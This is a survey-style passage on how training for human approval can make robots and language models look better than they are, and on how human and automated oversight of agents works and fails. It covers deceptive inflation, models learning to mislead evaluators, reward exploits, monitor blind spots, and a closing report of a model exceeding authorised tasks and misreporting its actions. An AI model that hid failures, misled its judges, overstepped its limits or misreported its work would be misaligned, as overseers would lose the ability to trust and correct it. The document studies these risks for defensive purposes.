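Their main example is a software agent that can suppress error messages, but the same numbers fit a robot arm that puts away dishes. The arm has put away the plates, which is worth 1 point, and can now try a wine glass. Shelving the glass adds 10 points and breaking it subtracts 5. The teacher judges the arm only from a photograph of the shelf and counter taken afterward. The arm can carry the glass over the counter, where the photograph would show any shards, or over a gap behind the counter, where they would fall out of sight. A hidden breakage subtracts 6 points, because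 someone may step on the shards.

If the photograph shows neither glass nor shards, the arm either left the glass alone or hid a breakage. A teacher who considers these equally likely values the result at $0.5\times1+0.5\times(1-6)=-2$. The table shows the average value of each choice in two cases. In case 1, the arm shelves the glass half the time and the teacher puts the chance of a hidden breakage at 50%. In case 2, the arm shelves the glass one time in ten and the teacher puts that chance at 90%.

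| What the arm does | Case 1: true value | Case 1: apparent value | Case 2: true value | Case 2: apparent value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the glass alone | 1.0 | −2.0 | 1.0 | −4.4 |
| Carries it over the counter | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Carries it over the gap | 3.0 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

In case 1, the counter is the better route, but training for approval favours the gap. This is deceptive inflation, and the teacher overestimates the arm by 1.5 points on average. A visible breakage brings the total to −4, so the gap looks better as long as the teacher values the ambiguous photograph above −4. Training would favour the counter only if the teacher were more than 83% sure that a missing glass meant a hidden breakage.

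In case 2, the arm should leave the glass alone, but a suspicious teacher rates that choice lowest. Training therefore favours carrying the glass over the counter in full view, even though the arm breaks nine in ten glasses that way. This failure is called overjustification, and it shows that telling teachers to be more suspicious can replace one failure with another.

A program that knew what the teacher believed could try to correct for those beliefs. Lang and colleagues tested this with a simulated evaluator in four cases, including the two above. Ordinary training failed in all four, and the correction led to the best policy in three. The correction failed in case 1 because a glass on the shelf looks the same whichever way it got there, so the teacher's answers can't show how much each route is worth. Case 2 has the same ambiguity, and the researchers attribute the correction's success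 there to luck. With real teachers, the program would also have to find out what they believe.

The gap between $G$ and $G_{\text{obs}}$ would disappear on average if the evaluator knew the policy exactly and reasoned perfectly. But a teacher judges proposals partly to find out what the policy is, so they lack this knowledge when they need it.

### Language models that became harder to check

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training on human feedback makes a model's mistakes harder for people to spot. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the family of methods that also produced the false grasp. One language model read long passages, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. Another wrote programs.

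The researchers trained the first model on predictors of human ratings from either the same task or general chatbot comparisons. They had noticed that people mostly checked programs with a few simple tests, so they rewarded the second model for writing programs that passed the two simplest tests.

The researchers then hired 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students with programming experience, who had ten minutes to judge each program. The evaluators didn't know whether each output was produced before or after training. They earned more for correct judgements.

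| Task and source of reward | Change in approval (percentage points) | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs they accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings from the same task | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general chatbot comparisons | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training barely changed how often the outputs were correct. The student evaluators didn't become careless, as they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests. But these programs were harder to read, and wrong ones could still pass every test an evaluator wrote. One such program passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The earlier model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%, but programs like it often failed the evaluator's first test.

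The training misled the people who judged the answers, even though they had not supplied the ratings used in it. This is the most relevant result for a household that plans to have a neighbour check its dish arm, because a neighbour who watches from the same place for the same few minutes will probably miss the same things as the teacher.

### A dispute about the experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that faults in the training setup caused much of the effect. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), but the code cut them off after fewer than 500. In about 87% of cases, the remaining text didn't contain enough information for the model to find the right answer. The reward predictors never saw the passage, so they could reward little except arguments that sounded good.

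After fixing these faults, Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with general chatbot preferences, this time using a newer model and letting it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed near 50%. When they put the cuts back and kept the newer model, it learned little, but its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. They did not repeat the other two settings or the human evaluations. For the programming task, they found that the code also cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, but they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect.

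Wen and colleagues defend their setup in a reply included in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique. They say such cuts are common in popular training software, and that they withheld the passage from the predictor to imitate people who don't have time to check long documents.

The critique is convincing about how often to expect the problem. The experiment can't show how much a well-designed training process misleads people, and the corrected run suggests that a model may learn the right answers if it can find them and the reward can distinguish them from wrong ones. But the evaluators did make mistakes, which is good evidence that people can become worse at judging a system when its training rewards appearance and there is no way to check the facts. The false grasp arose under similar conditions, except that a proper grasp was possible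 but harder.

### Tests with physical robots

No experiment seems to have tested whether training a physical robot for human approval makes people overrate it, though a small or little-known one may exist. The closest equivalent replaces the person with a learned model that scores the robot's behavior from images. *CriticHack* (2026) used one such model, Robometer, to train a real robot on a drawer task.

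Before this training, the robot succeeded in 10.8% of 120 trials and failed by going for the wrong object in 8.3%. Afterwards, it succeeded in 17.5% but went for the wrong object in 24.2%. Someone who counted only successes would have missed that this kind of failure had almost tripled. With a modified "re-rendered" version of the reward, the robot succeeded about as often but went for the wrong object in only 10.8% of trials. That is 13.3 percentage points lower than with the original reward, with an uncertainty of about 10 points either way. However, this is evidence about a machine judge, and a person might well have noticed the wrong object.

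### Better views and later verdicts

*AI Finds A Way* (2026) attributes the false grasp to the single viewpoint, which suggests adding cameras. Neither this paper nor OpenAI's announcement measures how much a second view would help human judges, and the theory suggests that partial coverage may not be enough. In case 1, a camera behind the counter that caught every breakage would reduce the apparent value of using the gap from 4.5 to 3.0, and training would favour the counter. A camera that caught 60% would reduce it only to 3.6, still above the counter's 3.5. These figures assume the teacher stays equally suspicious when neither camera shows a breakage. A teacher who trusts the new camera too much could make the problem worse.

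Another remedy is to wait for the outcome before judging. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *RLHS* with chatbots that gave advice on shopping, restaurants and courses. In one example, a customer wanted a television with 8K resolution, and none of the three on offer had it. A chatbot trained on immediate ratings falsely claimed that two of them did. Another, trained on ratings given after a simulated purchase and its outcome, told the truth.

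Training the shopping chatbot on immediate ratings raised its satisfaction scores while its real value to customers fell below zero, whereas training on delayed ratings raised both. The judges in training were language models, but Liang and colleagues also report that delayed ratings led to better results and higher satisfaction in a study with people. The outcomes can be simulated, as long as the chatbot's claims can't influence the simulation.

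This could work well for grasping, although Liang and colleagues didn't test robots. A hand in front of an object can look like it's grasping the object for two seconds, but it can't lift it. If each clip continued until the object should have been in the air, the teacher could easily spot the false grasp. Waiting helps only if the outcome eventually becomes visible, so the teacher in the dish example would have to look behind the counter.

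Lang and colleagues mention two other remedies that they did not test. One is to mix a few complete inspections, which take more effort, with many partial ones. The other is to let people ask the policy about what they couldn't see, though it's not yet clear how to get reliable answers. Wen and colleagues did test whether a detector could find wrong programs from the model's internal activity. The detector had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, but on their model it did little better than guessing.

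### Separating those who train from those who assess

New evaluators remove some biases, such as a teacher's pride in the robot's progress or habit of setting up scenes in which it succeeds. But they may share the blind spots that training has exploited. An assessor therefore needs to have had no part in the training and to have different information from the teacher. For the gripper, that information could come from a side view, a force sensor or pulling on the object. For the dish arm, the assessor could count the glasses before and after each job.

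Held-out trials with a fixed measure of success provide this kind of information. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, the benchmark's own tests exposed faulty programs that people had accepted. When the researchers rewarded the model for true correctness, it became more accurate and its remaining mistakes misled people far less often. This suggests that a household that has an objective measure should use it in training too.

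The measure used in training can't also serve as the independent check. If an engineer keeps adjusting the dish arm until the right number of glasses is on the shelf, the arm may learn to put broken glasses there. The final assessment should use a measure that training never rewarded, such as whether each glass holds water.

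## Observations of supervised robots and AI agents in use

Most experiments last an hour or two, but a robot or software agent at work may have a supervisor for months. The usual record of that supervision is a count of interventions, the times when a person takes control from the policy or stops it. A falling count can mean that the policy is improving, as developers often assume, or that the supervisor is noticing fewer of its mistakes.

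### How control passes between operator and robot

In *Robot Learning on the Job*, Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2022) describe Sirius, a system that keeps learning while the robot works. A robot arm first imitates a small set of demonstrations. It then does its job while an operator watches, ready to take over with a SpaceMouse, a hand controller that steers the gripper. At each moment, either the person or the policy has control:

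$$\pi_{\text{team}}(s)=I(s)\,\pi_{\text{person}}(s)+(1-I(s))\,\pi_{\text{robot}}(s)$$

Here $I(s)$ is 1 if the operator intervenes in situation $s$ and 0 otherwise. While one version of the policy runs, the program trains the next on the data collected so far.

An intervention shows the robot what to do and also indicates that the operator disapproved of what it was doing just before. Sirius uses both kinds of information by giving half of the total training weight to the operator's interventions and none to the 15 robot actions that precede each one. Those actions take about two seconds, the operator's average reaction time. The original demonstrations keep their share of the weight, and the robot's other actions get the rest.

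Suppose the record holds 1,000 steps: 200 from demonstrations, 100 from interventions, 50 from just before interventions and 650 ordinary robot steps. Each intervention step then counts five times, each demonstration step once and each ordinary robot step 0.46 times. If the operator misses a mistake that doesn't stop the task, such as putting a plate down too hard, the program treats it as ordinary behaviour and trains the robot to repeat it. An inattentive operator therefore makes the robot's training worse and its record less reliable.

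Liu and colleagues ran three rounds on two simulated tasks and two real ones (inserting gears and packing coffee pods). The share of steps under human control fell over the rounds. Each round ended once the operator had supplied a fixed amount of correction, so the share fell because the robot completed more steps between corrections.

In this case the fall does seem to reflect a better policy, because the policies also improved when the researchers tested them without an operator, in 32 trials for each real task. But the study took place in a university laboratory with one operator per task, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the results may depend on that person's skill and tolerance for risk. They treat interventions as a signal of the operator's trust, although they didn't ask what the operator believed or measure how closely the operator was watching.

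### Why nine interventions can mean ten errors or twenty

Without a separate test of the policy, the count of interventions is hard to interpret. Suppose two supervisors each watch 100 runs:

| | Attentive supervisor | Less attentive supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Errors the robot makes | 10 | 20 |
| Share the supervisor notices | 90% | 45% |
| Interventions | 9 | 9 |
| Errors that go uncorrected | 1 | 11 |

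The two records look the same, although the second robot makes twice as many errors and eleven times as many go uncorrected. If the second supervisor caught even fewer errors, only 30%, the number of corrections would drop to six and the robot would appear to have improved.

People also intervene when they don't need to. *Q-OIL* (2026) studied eight people, all familiar with remote control, as they supervised simulated robots that were learning. They tended to step in when progress stalled. The person's action was better than the robot's in only 52% to 70% of corrections, measured against a fully trained reference policy. If a cautious operator stepped in during one good run in ten, this would add nine interventions to the first record above and double the count, even though the robot hadn't changed.

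The amount of human control also depends on the rule for calling on a person. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) reports the share of steps under human control in a simulated task. The share was 20% when people chose when to step in, 27% when the robot asked for help because several versions of its policy disagreed, and 5.8% with the paper's own method, which first asks a question in words and requests physical help only if the robot can't find a suitable action. The paper counts each question as one step, on the grounds that answering is easier than steering the arm. *BEE* (2026), which compares several learning methods on a real robot, warns that its intervention rates are not directly comparable between methods.

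A second person could help to separate the two cases in the table by reviewing recordings of the runs, without knowing where the supervisor intervened. If the reviewer and the supervisor notice errors independently, the total is roughly

$$\text{errors}\approx\frac{\text{supervisor's finds}\times\text{reviewer's finds}}{\text{finds they share}}$$

If the reviewer finds ten errors and nine of them are among the supervisor's nine, the estimated total is ten. If only four or five of the ten are, the estimate is about 20. The method underestimates the total when both people miss the same errors, which is likely if they watch from the same camera.

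### Robots that call for help

Constant watching takes a lot of people's time, so later systems use a program to alert a person when to look. *Multi-Task Interactive Robot Fleet Learning with Visual World Models* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a successor called Sirius-Fleet. Operators watch everything only in the first round. After that, a program predicts what the robot's cameras are about to see. It alerts an operator if the predicted scene resembles the moments before earlier interventions or looks unlike the robot's past experience. The operator then watches and decides whether to take over.

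The program becomes more tolerant of unfamiliar scenes as the robot improves, and it judges improvement by the intervention rate. The published formula makes tolerance rise with the person's share of control, which is the opposite of the stated aim. The paper's graph uses the robot's share, $u$, instead, and this gives a sensible rule:

$$\theta=95.2-17.7\,e^{-3.2u}$$

A scene sets off the alarm if it is further from familiar scenes than $\theta$% of the scenes in a reference set are. About 14% of the reference scenes would set off the alarm when the robot handles 20% of the steps, and about 6% would when it handles 90%.

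However, $u$ rises when a supervisor overlooks mistakes, just as it does when the policy improves. The alarm then sounds less often, so the supervisor looks at the robot less and may overlook more. The other part of the alarm has the same weakness because it learns to recognise trouble from what operators chose to correct.

The design risks this feedback loop, but the researchers did not observe it in their study, which involved five operators. They also tested the policies without help, and success rose by 13% in simulation and 45% on real robots. A household that relied only on the intervention rate would not have that check.

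Yu, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *ARMADA*, built an alarm that compares the current run with the demonstrations and queues a request for the next free operator. Over three rounds of four laboratory tasks, the intervention rate fell by 23.3 percentage points, compared with 8.8 for Sirius. Part of that gap may come from ARMADA's higher rate in the first round, which arose because it sometimes returns the robot to an earlier position while a person resets the scene. But ARMADA's average gain in task success was also more than four times that of Sirius.

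ARMADA's alarm makes mistakes. In one comparison, it went off during 98% of failed attempts to pour marbles but only 78% of failed attempts to hang up a mug. An operator who responds only to alarms would miss the other 22%, so a shift with few alarms may just mean that the alarm missed failures. The alarm also went off when a robot took a long time to grasp a mug but eventually succeeded.

Using more robots produces more data but doesn't necessarily make supervisors better informed. *Learning While Deploying* (2026) trained one policy on 16 two-armed robots, using their own attempts and human interventions, and reached an average success rate of 95% on eight tasks, including restocking groceries. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) trained a policy on the outcomes of attempts by 96 robots, without collecting any corrections. The method leaves out interventions by design, so supervisors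 can't take their absence as evidence that the robots are competent.

Leaving corrections out can be justified. In one of *BEE*'s comparisons, a method that simply imitated the operator's corrections performed worse than the policy it started from, which had succeeded about 90% of the time.

### A robot on a production line

In these studies, researchers chose the tasks and supplied the operators, although they describe the tests as "deployment". A pilot at BMW's car plant in Spartanburg was closer to ordinary work. Assembly Magazine (2025) reports that two humanoid robots loaded sheet-metal parts into a welding fixture there over 11 months, with targets for speed, accuracy and interventions. Figure AI, which made the robots, reports totals of more than 90,000 parts and 1,250 hours in *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW*.

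According to heise online's *Humanoid robot Figure 02 helps build over 30,000 BMW X3s*, the targets were more than 99% accurate placement per shift and no human interventions. The totals average 72 parts an hour, or about 720 in a ten-hour shift, so 99% accuracy would still allow about seven misplaced parts. A shift without interventions is therefore reassuring only if someone also counts the misplaced parts. The totals don't show what the people beside the robots believed about them, or whether they watched less closely as the months passed.

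### Supervising a car

A driver who supervises a partly automated car has a similar job, but the car doesn't usually learn anything when the driver takes the wheel. The manufacturer may use records of takeovers to train a later version. Until then, a driver who corrects the car at a junction has no reason to expect it to do better there next time. People who correct a learning robot do expect it to improve, and they could easily make the mistake of expecting the same from a car.

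The driver's own experience is also weak evidence about rare errors. Suppose someone drives for 250 hours a year in a car that makes a dangerous error once every 1,000 hours on average. If errors occur at random, the driver has a 78% chance of a year without one. In a car that makes these errors five times as often, the chance is still 29%. After a year without an error, either driver would have good reason to feel that the car handles their roads well, and would have had little practice at stepping in.

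Accident investigations can show in detail how a supervisor's mental model failed. The crew of the *Royal Majesty*, for example, kept relying on a faulty navigation system until the ship ran aground. But because investigations begin only after an accident, they can't show how often supervisors catch a problem in time. Measuring that would require records from ordinary journeys, including where drivers were looking.

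### How people give a software agent more freedom

Software agents provide much larger records. Claude Code is an Anthropic agent that edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. When Anthropic collected the data for *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Claude Code asked for approval before each such action by default. Users' approvals resemble a teacher's verdicts, but they determine only what the agent may do next and do not train it.

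According to a Blockchain News summary, new users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns (single stretches of work by the agent) compared with 5% for new users. Turns at the 99.9th percentile of length grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes in about three months. The median stayed at about 45 seconds, according to jc-aiwiki.

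More interruptions need not mean that experienced users trust the agent less. Someone who approves every action can stop a bad one by refusing it, while someone who has switched approvals off has to interrupt. Could this switch explain the whole increase? Suppose turns are spread evenly over sessions and each type of session has a fixed interruption rate, $m$ with manual approval and $a$ without:

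$$0.8m+0.2a=5\%,\qquad 0.6m+0.4a=9\%$$

The solution is $m=1\%$ and $a=21\%$. People without approvals would have to interrupt about twenty times as often as people with them, which seems a lot. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks or have learned to recognise when the agent is going wrong.

Anthropic interprets the figures as a gradual build-up of trust, but adds that because manual approval is the default, some users may be changing the settings to suit themselves as they get to know the product (*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, 2026, The Greek Courier's copy). People who dislike the agent also tend to stop using it, so those who reach 750 sessions are a selected group.

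The study also concludes that people give models less freedom than the models can handle. This would be undertrust on a large scale, but usage records alone can't establish it. They show what users allowed and when users interrupted, but not whether an allowed action was harmless or a mistake that nobody discovered until later.

### How many bad actions people notice

Anthropic published more direct evidence in August 2026, when it made an automatic check of each action the default on several plans, in place of manual approval. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests. Anthropic suspects that many approve by reflex, which it calls "approval fatigue" in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. But the high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because a perfectly careful user would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless.

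To find out what people miss, someone has to plant errors. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research company. Partway through each tester's session, one request displayed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. (Approving it had no effect.) The published totals give the following breakdown:

| | Automatic check blocked it | Automatic check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 |
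| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Testers rejected only 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while the automatic check blocked 89%. Testers also did worse as sessions went on, rejecting about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests. This is discouraging for someone who judges a dish arm's proposals all afternoon.

The table also shows that the testers would have added little to the automatic check. They rejected six of the 116 commands it allowed, compared with the roughly 16 expected if their misses had been independent of its misses. Adding a person as a second check would have raised the share of commands caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

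These testers had less reason to be careful than real users, because they weren't working on their own projects and a bad command could not destroy their files. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in showing that the new default was safe. In real use, among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested was also less common with the automatic check (2.4% of sessions) than with manual approval (6.3%). But users chose their own settings, perhaps for different kinds of work, and a model graded the harm. The experiment with planted commands is stronger evidence because both checks judged the same commands.

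Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans it presented, compared with 3% of its individual requests. Plans may be easier to judge because they show what the agent is trying to do. Users may also reject a safe plan because they want something different. The plans contained no planted errors, so these rates don't show whether users notice bad plans more reliably than bad requests.

Planted errors could also supply the missing number in the example with nine interventions. A robot company could occasionally show a remote operator a recording of a failed run as if it were live. An operator with a low intervention count who catches nine out of ten such recordings probably leaves few errors uncorrected, while one who catches fewer than half may leave many. The recordings should include subtle failures, because an operator who notices a dropped plate may still miss a cracked one.

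A company can also decide whether to deploy a system based on its own tests instead of its users' approvals. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after finding in internal tests that the model tended to exceed its authorised tasks and sometimes misreported what it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).
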